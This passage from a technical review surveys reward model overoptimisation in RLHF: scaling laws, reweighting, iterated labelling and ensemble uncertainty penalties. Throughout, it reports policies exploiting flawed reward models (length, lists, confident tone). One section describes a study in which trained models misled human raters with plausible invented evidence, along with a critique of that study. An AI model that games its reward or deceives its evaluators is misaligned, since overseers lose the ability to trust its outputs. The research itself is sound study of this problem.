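The coefficient $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ the later damage, and their values depend on the method and the reward model. Under best-of-N, gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it falls more gently and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted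 the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried. That formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Random noise in the proxy would not normally make the true reward fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher score raises the true reward by a fixed fraction of the gain in score. This fraction is one half when the variances are equal. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better among the labelled responses, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than people want.

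With larger reward models, gold reward peaked later and higher, because $b$ shrank smoothly as the number of parameters grew while $a$ barely changed under reinforcement learning. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not change it. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than a smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

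In PPO runs with different values of β, a stronger KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy, which is the result most at odds with common practice. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would have done. It did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards. This is expected, since the exact KL-penalised solution is the policy with the highest proxy reward for its KL divergence, whatever its true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they left the penalty out of all their other PPO runs.

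KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO's gold reward peaked somewhat higher.

### Similar curves without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimisation in DPO, which has no separate reward model, and in two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 in place of the gold model to compare each summary with the one in the dataset.

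The summaries improved and then got worse as the KL divergence grew. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well, so these data don't particularly support the logarithm. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

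Similar curves can have different causes. A policy trained with PPO reaches overrated responses by generating them, but a policy trained with DPO learns only from stored comparisons and generates no responses during training. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues point to the loss function, which leaves the probabilities of many responses outside the dataset undetermined.

### Why unlimited old data may not be enough

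More comparisons delay overoptimisation, but even an infinite supply can fail to prevent it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show why in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model that is too simple to represent the true reward can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on which responses appear most often in the training data. Once the policy has changed, the approximation that was best for the old responses is generally no longer best for the new ones.

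Suppose a reward model can score a response only by multiplying its length by a slope. Responses have a length of 1, 2 or 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so medium length is best. The policy that produced the labelled data wrote short responses 50% of the time, medium ones 45% and long ones 5%. Most comparisons between different lengths are then between short and medium responses, and the Bradley-Terry fit on unlimited data gives a slope of about +0.56. A policy trained on that score shifts towards long responses. If it ends up with 5% short, 45% medium and 50% long, the best slope for its own responses is about −0.56. The slope fitted to the old data therefore has the wrong sign for the new policy, and collecting more of the old data only makes the estimate of +0.56 more precise.

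The problem disappears if the reward model can give each length its own score, because it then recovers 0, 1 and 0 (up to a constant) from either dataset. This kind of failure therefore requires both a shift in the responses and an inadequate reward model.

Importance weights correct the fit without new labels. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ produced the labelled responses and π is the current policy, each comparison between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ counts

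$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

times in the reward model's loss. In the example, long responses have become ten times as common and short ones a tenth as common. Comparisons of medium with long responses therefore get a weight of 10, those of short with medium a weight of 0.1, and those of short with long a weight of 1. These weights turn the old mix of comparisons into the new one, and the fitted slope becomes −0.56. The method assumes that people's preferences have stayed the same and that the old policy could have produced everything the current one produces.

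Ackermann and colleagues prove that if no weight exceeds $W$, the reweighted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy as the number of comparisons $N$ grows. The sampling term in their bound is proportional to $W/\sqrt{N}$. If the largest weight were 100, the same guarantee would require 10,000 times as many comparisons as it would without reweighting. For a language model, the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so $W$ can be extremely large.

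### What Ackermann and colleagues tried

An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs at the start, and no labels were added later. Training then ran in stages. Each stage reweighted the original comparisons, retrained the reward model on them, and ran PPO for 100,000 samples. Each new stage also set the reference policy for the KL penalty to the latest policy, and reset the value function and the optimiser.

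The next table gives win rates, the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to the one in the dataset. The figures for Pythia 1B on summaries are averages of three runs, with standard deviations between 1.7 and 2.9 points. All other figures come from single runs.

| Policy and task | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
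| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Standard training means PPO, except for the largest model, which used GRPO throughout. The improvement is large and consistent on summaries but small on chat. The jump for Pythia 2.8B probably overstates the benefit, because PPO did worse on that model than on the smaller Pythia model, and worse than DPO, which reached 64.8%. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, three stages raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra computation was modest, with a run taking 653 minutes instead of 549.

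### Whether the weights explain the gain

In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues kept the weights from exploding by raising each one to the power 0.001, which flattens a ratio of $e^{100}$ to 1.1. They also replaced the old policy's probability in the denominator with a blend of 90% old and 10% current, which caps the ratio at 10. By their formula, the largest possible weight was $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002, and a comparison with a ratio of $e^{-100}$ still had a weight of 0.9. In the length example, the power alone would change the weights of 10 and 0.1 to 1.002 and 0.998, and the slope would stay at +0.56.

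They suggest that a power of 0.001 roughly amounts to taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios in a 106-token response. But that mean would require a power of about 0.01, nearly ten times as large. Larger powers did not clearly help. In two-stage runs without blending, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. At a power of 0.03, a ratio of $e^{100}$ becomes 20, so the strength of the correction varied greatly over this range, yet the win rates showed no visible trend. Stronger weights also add noise, which could have hidden a benefit.

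An ablation, in which Ackermann and colleagues applied parts of the method separately, suggests a different main cause. It used Pythia 1B on summaries, with one run for each version:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL reference moved to the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

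Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced about two-thirds of the improvement from 59.6% to 71.7%. The remaining 4.2 points are fewer than the difference between two of the paper's own single-run results for PPO, 59.6% and 64.4%. Some of the remainder might also come from retraining the reward model, regardless of the weighting. Isolating the effect of the weighting would require a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which the paper doesn't include.

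The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective suggests why equal weights might do nearly as well. Suppose the three stages use reward models $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and each stage reaches its optimum before the reference moves. The final policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r_1 + r_2 + r_3)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. This is the same policy that a single stage would produce with the average of the three reward models and a third of the penalty. Averaging can cancel errors that the reward models do not share, and lowering the penalty lets the policy move further. Ackermann and colleagues did find that a weaker penalty improved ordinary PPO, though not to the level of their full method. They did not tune β for their own method.

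Their theory also implies that the reward model should be retrained after every policy update, since each update changes the ideal weights. In practice, retraining every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect that the value function, which restarts at each stage, needs time to become accurate. They may well be right, but this experiment still doesn't support the idea that reward models quickly go out of date.

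The best evidence for importance weighting itself is a small demonstration in which a policy chooses points on a plane. The reward model had only four hidden units, and the weights were not flattened. Under ordinary PPO, the reward model became less accurate on the policy's own choices and progress stalled, whereas three stages of training with reweighting produced a policy close to the best possible. The correction therefore works when the importance ratios are manageable. In the language-model runs, the staged procedure clearly helps, but the weights were so nearly equal that they are unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

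### Collecting new preferences each round

The direct remedy for outdated comparisons is to label responses from the current policy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, and suppose $a$ and $b$ stay the same. Each round then adds $\tfrac{d}{k}\big(a - b\log\tfrac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total exceeds that of a single round by

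$$b\,d \log k.$$

Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,b\,d$, but going from three to four adds only $0.29\,b\,d$. They did not test the prediction.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models 70 million (160 million in some runs), and their gold model 7 billion. In each round, they sampled two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, had the gold model label them, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so policies could move hundreds of nats from the starting model.

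In the first round, the gold score collapsed at high KL divergence and fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive there if each round restarted the policy from the original model. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed with each round. The gains diminished after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This was at least partly because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, while the one trained only on the latest responses had 1,000. Wolf and colleagues also tried drawing a fixed number of comparisons from all the rounds, but this was only slightly better than using the latest ones. That result also suggests that the amount of data mattered more than including comparisons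 from earlier policies. Gao and colleagues' threshold of roughly 2,000 comparisons falls between the two dataset sizes, although it may not carry over to different models.

The latest-only runs are more informative about distribution shift. In the first and fourth rounds, the reward model trained on the same number of comparisons and the policy started from the same model. The main difference was which policy had generated the labelled responses. The fourth round had a much better gold score at high KL divergence, so labels on an optimised policy's responses were more useful than an equal number of labels on the original model's, as one would expect from the coverage bound. The evidence is weaker than for the other configurations because Wolf and colleagues had only four seeds for this one.

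A better reward model doesn't automatically repair a policy that a worse one has damaged, so restarting the policy also mattered. When each round continued from the previous policy, training overoptimised again in the second round, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then the policy's outputs had become less varied, so further training had little to select from. Starting each round from a blend of the previous policy's parameters and those it started from gave steadier progress, particularly with the larger reward model, but did not rescue the worst runs.

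Ackermann and colleagues continued from the latest policy in every stage without this trouble. They used a much stronger KL penalty, and in the runs they plotted, the policy stayed within about 80 nats of its starting point. Developers who continue training from the latest policy may therefore need to stop each round before the damage is serious. Those who restart can tolerate overoptimisation in early rounds and use those policies mainly to generate responses to label, but they lose the policy's genuine progress each round.

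Wolf and colleagues connect their loop to the stable-point theorem, and note that training with PPO generally violates the theorem's sensitivity condition. Their scores flatten, which is compatible with the loop approaching a stable point, but four rounds are too few to distinguish that from slow drift. Even a plateau in the average score would not prove that the reward model had stopped changing.

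### What a gold model leaves out

All of these experiments treat the gold model's score as correct, even where a person would disagree with it. Gao and colleagues regard this as their main limitation. Real labels can differ from what people want, for instance when a rater chooses an answer that only looks right, and experiments with a gold model cannot show a policy learning to exploit that difference.

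A gold model is also an unusually consistent rater. Those used by Gao and by Ackermann always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the labels had no random noise or disagreement between raters. A fixed gold model's preferences also stay the same however many similar answers it scores. Experiments with one can therefore isolate the shift in responses, but they do not test shifts in what people want.

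A gold model also becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from ordinary responses. It was trained on people's judgements of those responses, so its scores for the strange outputs of a heavily optimised policy are extrapolations too. If the gold and proxy models both overrate a confident tone, both scores rise as the policy adopts it, and the experiment records an improvement. If the gold model underrates good but unfamiliar answers, the experiment exaggerates the damage. Neither error would be visible in the curves, and both are more likely after heavy optimisation, when overoptimisation is most severe.

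### Raters who became easier to mislead

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested policies with human raters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests. They paid 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after PPO, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Each task had an independent standard of correctness.

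| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training raised raters' approval but hardly changed correctness. With the task-specific reward model, raters' judgments became less accurate than chance. Raters still put in as much effort as before. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. After training, wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed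 the simple tests that raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and raters accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the flawed rewards.

This looks like overoptimisation against human judgement itself, which anyone using raters' approval as the true reward would miss. But the training set-up had serious faults. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. A policy trained this way can only learn to sound right. In the paper's reruns of the original set-up, the policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

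Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the whole passage, using a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain depended on the full passage. Wen and colleagues told them that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate raters who cannot check everything.

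Real raters who had the full passage accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies, and the critique does not overturn that finding. It does undermine the inference that ordinary training from feedback produces such policies. The experiment is better read as an extreme case of a reward model that lacks the features a judgement depends on, which neither more labels nor importance weights could have fixed. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three settings. Their objection applies less to the programming result, because the experiment's code cut off only about a third of the programming prompts. However, it also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

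*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that human annotators and AI judges often failed to notice when an experimenter had swapped their stated preference for the opposite one, and that standard measures of reward-model quality did not detect the corrupted labels.

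## Experiments on penalising or exploring uncertain rewards

New labels correct a reward model only after the policy has moved and raters have judged the results. Developers can act earlier if they know which scores are unreliable. They can lower uncertain scores to keep the policy near responses that the labelled data cover, or raise them so that the policy produces uncertain responses for raters to judge. Both approaches need an uncertainty estimate that is large where the reward model is wrong.

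### Estimating uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives scores without a margin of error. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and to use the spread of their scores as the measure of uncertainty. Chance alone can make that spread wide. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons, and the models gave widely different scores to a single answer about who created Superman.

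The spread of scores across reward models is meaningful only if the scores share a zero point, which training on comparisons does not set. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Several large reward models also take up a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that uses less, with three linear output layers on one shared network. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, this ensemble reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models.

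A Bayesian last layer goes further and keeps a single reward model, treating only the weights of its final linear layer as uncertain. Let $e$ be the vector of features that the network passes to that layer for a given response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compute

$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \kappa I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

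where the sum runs over all responses in the preference data, and $b$ and $\kappa$ are constants. If $n$ labelled responses have a certain feature at strength 1 and nothing else overlaps with it, the uncertainty of a new response with that feature is $b/\sqrt{\kappa+n}$. A hundred times as many examples make it about ten times smaller. The estimate is therefore high for responses whose features are rare in the labelled data. But the formula only counts examples, so it gives a low uncertainty to any common feature, even if the reward model has learned to value that feature wrongly.

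The Laplace approximation is a similar method that fits a normal distribution to the last layer's weights, using the curvature of the training loss, and requires no change to training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to a final layer of about 512 parameters.

A third option is to train the reward model to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does this and estimates a response's uncertainty by comparing its predicted distribution with those of recently sampled responses. The spread of a predicted distribution may reflect disagreement between raters, which more labels would not reduce. The recent responses also change with the policy, so a slow drift might never raise the estimated uncertainty.

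### From a distribution to a single score

Training needs one number per response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one by imagining an adversary who can replace the estimated reward distribution $p$ with a less favourable one, $Q$, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of $Q$ from $p$. The adversary's best choice is to reweight $p$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$, which favours low rewards. The average reward under that choice, plus the cost, is the effective reward:

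$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of $p$, and $\kappa_3$ measures its skew. Three common ways of combining an ensemble's scores follow from this formula. When β is very large, the adversary leaves $p$ almost unchanged, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives worst-case training. If $p$ is normal, every term after the second is zero, leaving the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

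In the example of a 1% class that the reward model overrates by 0.5, β was 0.084 and the class grew to 80% of responses. Suppose the ensemble's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 for that class and zero for ordinary responses. The penalty is $0.3^2/(2 \times 0.084) = 0.54$, which cancels the false bonus and keeps the class below 1%. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the penalty is 0.015 and the class still reaches 76%. The reward model's error is the same in both cases, but the penalty cancels it only if the standard deviation is about 0.29 or more.

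Small ensembles estimate the variance poorly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/4}$, or about 71%, so the penalty of 0.54 has a standard error of 0.38. About a quarter of the time, the penalty is less than half its proper size, and the class then grows to at least 14% of responses. Training makes this worse by favouring responses whose uncertainty the ensemble understates.

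The normal approximation can also penalise disagreement too heavily. Suppose eight of ten members give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0. With β at 0.084, the exact formula gives 0.14, while the mean minus the variance penalty gives −0.26, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default, because skew is even harder to estimate than variance from a handful of members.

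A developer who cares only about expected reward would use the mean and ignore uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, with a Bayesian last layer, averaging each advantage over the possible weights gives the ordinary update of Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. To change training, the uncertainty has to enter in another way, such as through the probability that an advantage has the wrong sign, which is 31% for an advantage half as large as its standard error. Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective reward that favours uncertainty, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which adds $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ to the mean when the reward is normally distributed. Probability theory alone therefore does not determine whether uncertainty should count against a response. Penalising it reflects a judgement that undeserved high scores do more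 harm than missed opportunities.

### The first ensemble experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model design with open models. Their main ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, while the gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

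With best-of-N at N = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. Under noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the lowest score or subtracting a multiple of the variance did not. With PPO, these last two methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a much larger penalty (β = 0.2) to prevent overoptimisation, which greatly reduced performance.

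Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between ensemble members during PPO. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty, which kept the policy where the members agreed. The penalty's weight was 0.1, whereas the formula $1/(2\beta)$ would give 50 with β at 0.01. The exact weight mattered little in their tests. These experiments support penalising disagreement, but not the particular weight that the theory recommends. Hahami and colleagues stress that the adversary's β need not equal the β of the KL penalty, and suggest that a freely chosen weight may compensate for badly calibrated variances.

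Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds were each used to pick the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. Training the policy with reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

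Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked best. In best-of-N selection on Reddit summaries, the summaries they chose beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. The judge for these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. Evaluating the reinforcement-learning runs with a separately trained language model instead revealed more overoptimisation.

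Even the best ensembles did not stop several kinds of exploitation. In the assistant preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but about half of the policy's answers did after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When policies were rewarded for factual consistency, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained against individual ensemble members changed in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but understate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

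### Errors that every member shares

A short calculation shows what disagreement leaves out. Suppose each member's error on a response is $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all members and $u_j$ is particular to member $j$, with all of these independent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that for $J$ members

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

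An error shared by every reward model in an ensemble stays in the mean score however many models there are, and it has no effect on their disagreement. No analysis of the scores alone can identify it, because the scores would be the same if the response's true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount. Detecting it takes outside evidence about quality, such as an answer key or new human labels.

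*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result about training. As an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on their average converges to the one that the true reward would produce, provided the models are unbiased. If they share a bias, the policy converges to the one that suits the biased average.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four real evaluators provided as much information as about 1.5 independent ones. If every pair of evaluators were equally correlated, the correlation would be 0.56, and a panel of such evaluators, however large, would never be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones. The panel of four may have been equivalent to more than 1.5, because they measured errors against another learned model, and noise in that model's scores looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

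They also compared six ways of using five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The full panel chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did, and inflated the scores of the chosen answers less. But no other rule, including using the lowest score or penalising uncertainty, chose detectably better answers than using the mean. Differences were hard to detect because there were only 120 test problems and the small generator solved only 3% of attempts. Still, the results do not support the idea that a more cautious rule can make up for evaluators' errors when they share them.

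### Penalties from a single reward model

Subtracting each response's uncertainty from its score can be too pessimistic. Suppose two responses have values of +1 and −1 on the same feature, and the weight on that feature is uncertain. If the weight is too high, the first response scores too high and the second too low. An error in the weight cannot make both scores too high, yet the penalty lowers both.

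Zhang and colleagues avoid this by looking for a single set of last-layer weights, within the range the data allow, that makes the policy's average reward as low as possible relative to a set of reference answers. The policy then trains against those weights. They compared policies of 7 billion parameters on dialogue and on Reddit summaries, using GPT-4 together with human judges. Ties make up the rest of each comparison:

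| Comparison | Dialogue: wins, losses | Summaries: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response, against PPO | 33.5%, 27.0% | 50%, 30% |
| Full method, against PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75%, 18% |
| Full method, against PPO with reference answers | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55%, 39% |
| Full method, against a penalty from three 7-billion-parameter reward models | 29.3%, 21.9% | 60%, 33% |

On summaries, the advantage over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also gets the reference answers. Much of the gain therefore comes from having good answers to imitate, although the uncertainty estimate still seems to help. The improvement on dialogue is smaller but depends less on the reference answers.

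*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a related penalty based on how far a response's features are from those of the fine-tuned starting model's responses. In effect, the penalty discourages any feature that is rare in the starting model's responses.

Banerjee and Gopalan put the uncertainty into the KL penalty instead. Their constraint multiplies each response's log ratio by the variance of its reward, so the penalty is larger for moving probability towards an uncertain response. They prove, for a similar constraint on squared changes in probability, that including the variances does not make the trained policy more likely to end up worse than the reference policy. In a simulation with 1,000 possible responses and variances from 3 to 100, the weighting left the average return at 4.64 but cut its standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.04. When all the variances lay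 between 70 and 100, the weighting made little difference.

The theorem assumes independent errors that average zero and have known variances, which rules out errors shared by the whole ensemble. This method could do harm when such errors occur. If the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.3 for ordinary responses but 0.05 for a class that every member overrates, the penalty for moving towards that class is 36 times weaker.

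### Uncertainty on a trained policy's responses

An uncertainty estimate can be accurate on the labelled data but fail on the responses that training produces. Zhang and colleagues checked this most directly by training a policy with PPO, saving its responses every ten steps, and comparing the estimated uncertainty with the gap between the proxy reward and the score of a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Their last-layer estimate rose with the gap on both datasets, as did the spread of scores from three 7-billion-parameter reward models. The spread from three 3-billion-parameter models was only weakly related to the gap, and on summaries the correlation was negative.

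This is encouraging, but the uncertainty and the gap both tend to grow during training, so they would be correlated even if the estimate did not distinguish the more overrated of two responses from the same step. A penalty on individual responses requires that distinction. The gap would also exclude any errors that the gold model shares with the reward models.

Different measures of uncertainty can conflict. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, then continued training against an ensemble of three reward models. As β rose from 0.31 to 2.38, the policy's responses moved closer to the reward models' training data in feature space, but the ensemble's average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09. Penalties based on distance and disagreement would therefore have ranked the three policies in opposite orders.

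Sahoo and colleagues also report that a higher β led to more exploitation of the reward, but the evidence is weak. They compared three settings of β, which would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. For most of training, the normalised proxy reward was also below the normalised accuracy, which is the opposite of overoptimisation. They did not test an uncertainty penalty.

Afrin and Shihab used outside evidence, two independent measures of quality for pairs of answers, to derive an upper limit on how far the winning answer's score can exceed its quality. With 80 pairs, the estimated variance was only 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, which made the limit no tighter than the range of possible scores. They calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

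### Guarding against a shift in the data

Distributionally robust training chooses the policy that performs best under the worst-case data distribution within a set distance of the observed one, without estimating an uncertainty for each response. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) applies this to changes in what people prefer, such as those caused by a different mix of users.

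The distance measure determines which shifts the method covers. With KL divergence, the adversary can only give more weight to comparisons already in the dataset, so training concentrates on the ones the policy fits worst. With Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data must move, the adversary can also alter the examples slightly, so training discourages policies that are very sensitive to such changes.

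In theory, robust training need not require much more data than ordinary training. Sahu and Wells prove that the squared error of the policy's $d$ parameters shrinks like $d/n$ for $n$ comparisons, the same rate as without robustness. Earlier analyses of robust training gave $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving the squared error now takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the data cover those features. In their experiments, the method did better than earlier robust and ordinary methods on mixtures of preferences it had not trained on. The method protects against shifts up to the chosen distance, but a policy under strong optimisation can move much further.

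### Seeking out uncertain responses

The drawback of penalising uncertain rewards is that the policy stops producing the responses that raters would need to see to correct the reward model. This matters most for responses that the reward model underrates.

In the 1% example, an overrating of 0.5 means that the reward model expects the class to win 62% of comparisons with ordinary responses, when the true figure is 50%. About 67 such comparisons would put that difference at two standard errors. The number of labels needed to collect them depends on which policy supplies the pairs:

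| Policy that supplies the pairs | Share of the class | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | about 3,400 |
| Trained policy, class overrated by 0.5 | 80% | about 200 |
| Trained policy, class underrated by 0.5 | 1 in 38,000 | about 1.3 million |
| The same, with an uncertainty bonus of 0.54 | 1.5% | about 2,200 |

Training makes responses that the reward model overrates more common, so these errors are easy to correct if raters keep judging the policy's output. Responses that the reward model underrates become so rare that raters almost never see them, and penalising uncertainty would make them even rarer. Raising uncertain scores, which researchers call optimism, leads the policy to produce these responses again.

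*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes how several algorithms do this without estimating uncertainty directly. They fit the next reward model by maximising

$$-\text{loss on the labels} + \alpha \max_\pi J(r,\pi),$$

where $J$ is the KL-penalised objective and α sets the strength of the bonus. Among reward functions that explain the labels about equally well, this favours one under which some policy could do very well. The policy then tries the responses that look promising, and the new labels confirm or correct their scores. These algorithms come with proofs that they learn efficiently.

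The number of labels required by the early guarantees grew exponentially with the range of the rewards. A response whose reward is lower by 10 wins only about one comparison in 22,000, so such lopsided comparisons carry little information. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later methods that avoid the exponential factor by measuring regret in preferences instead of rewards.

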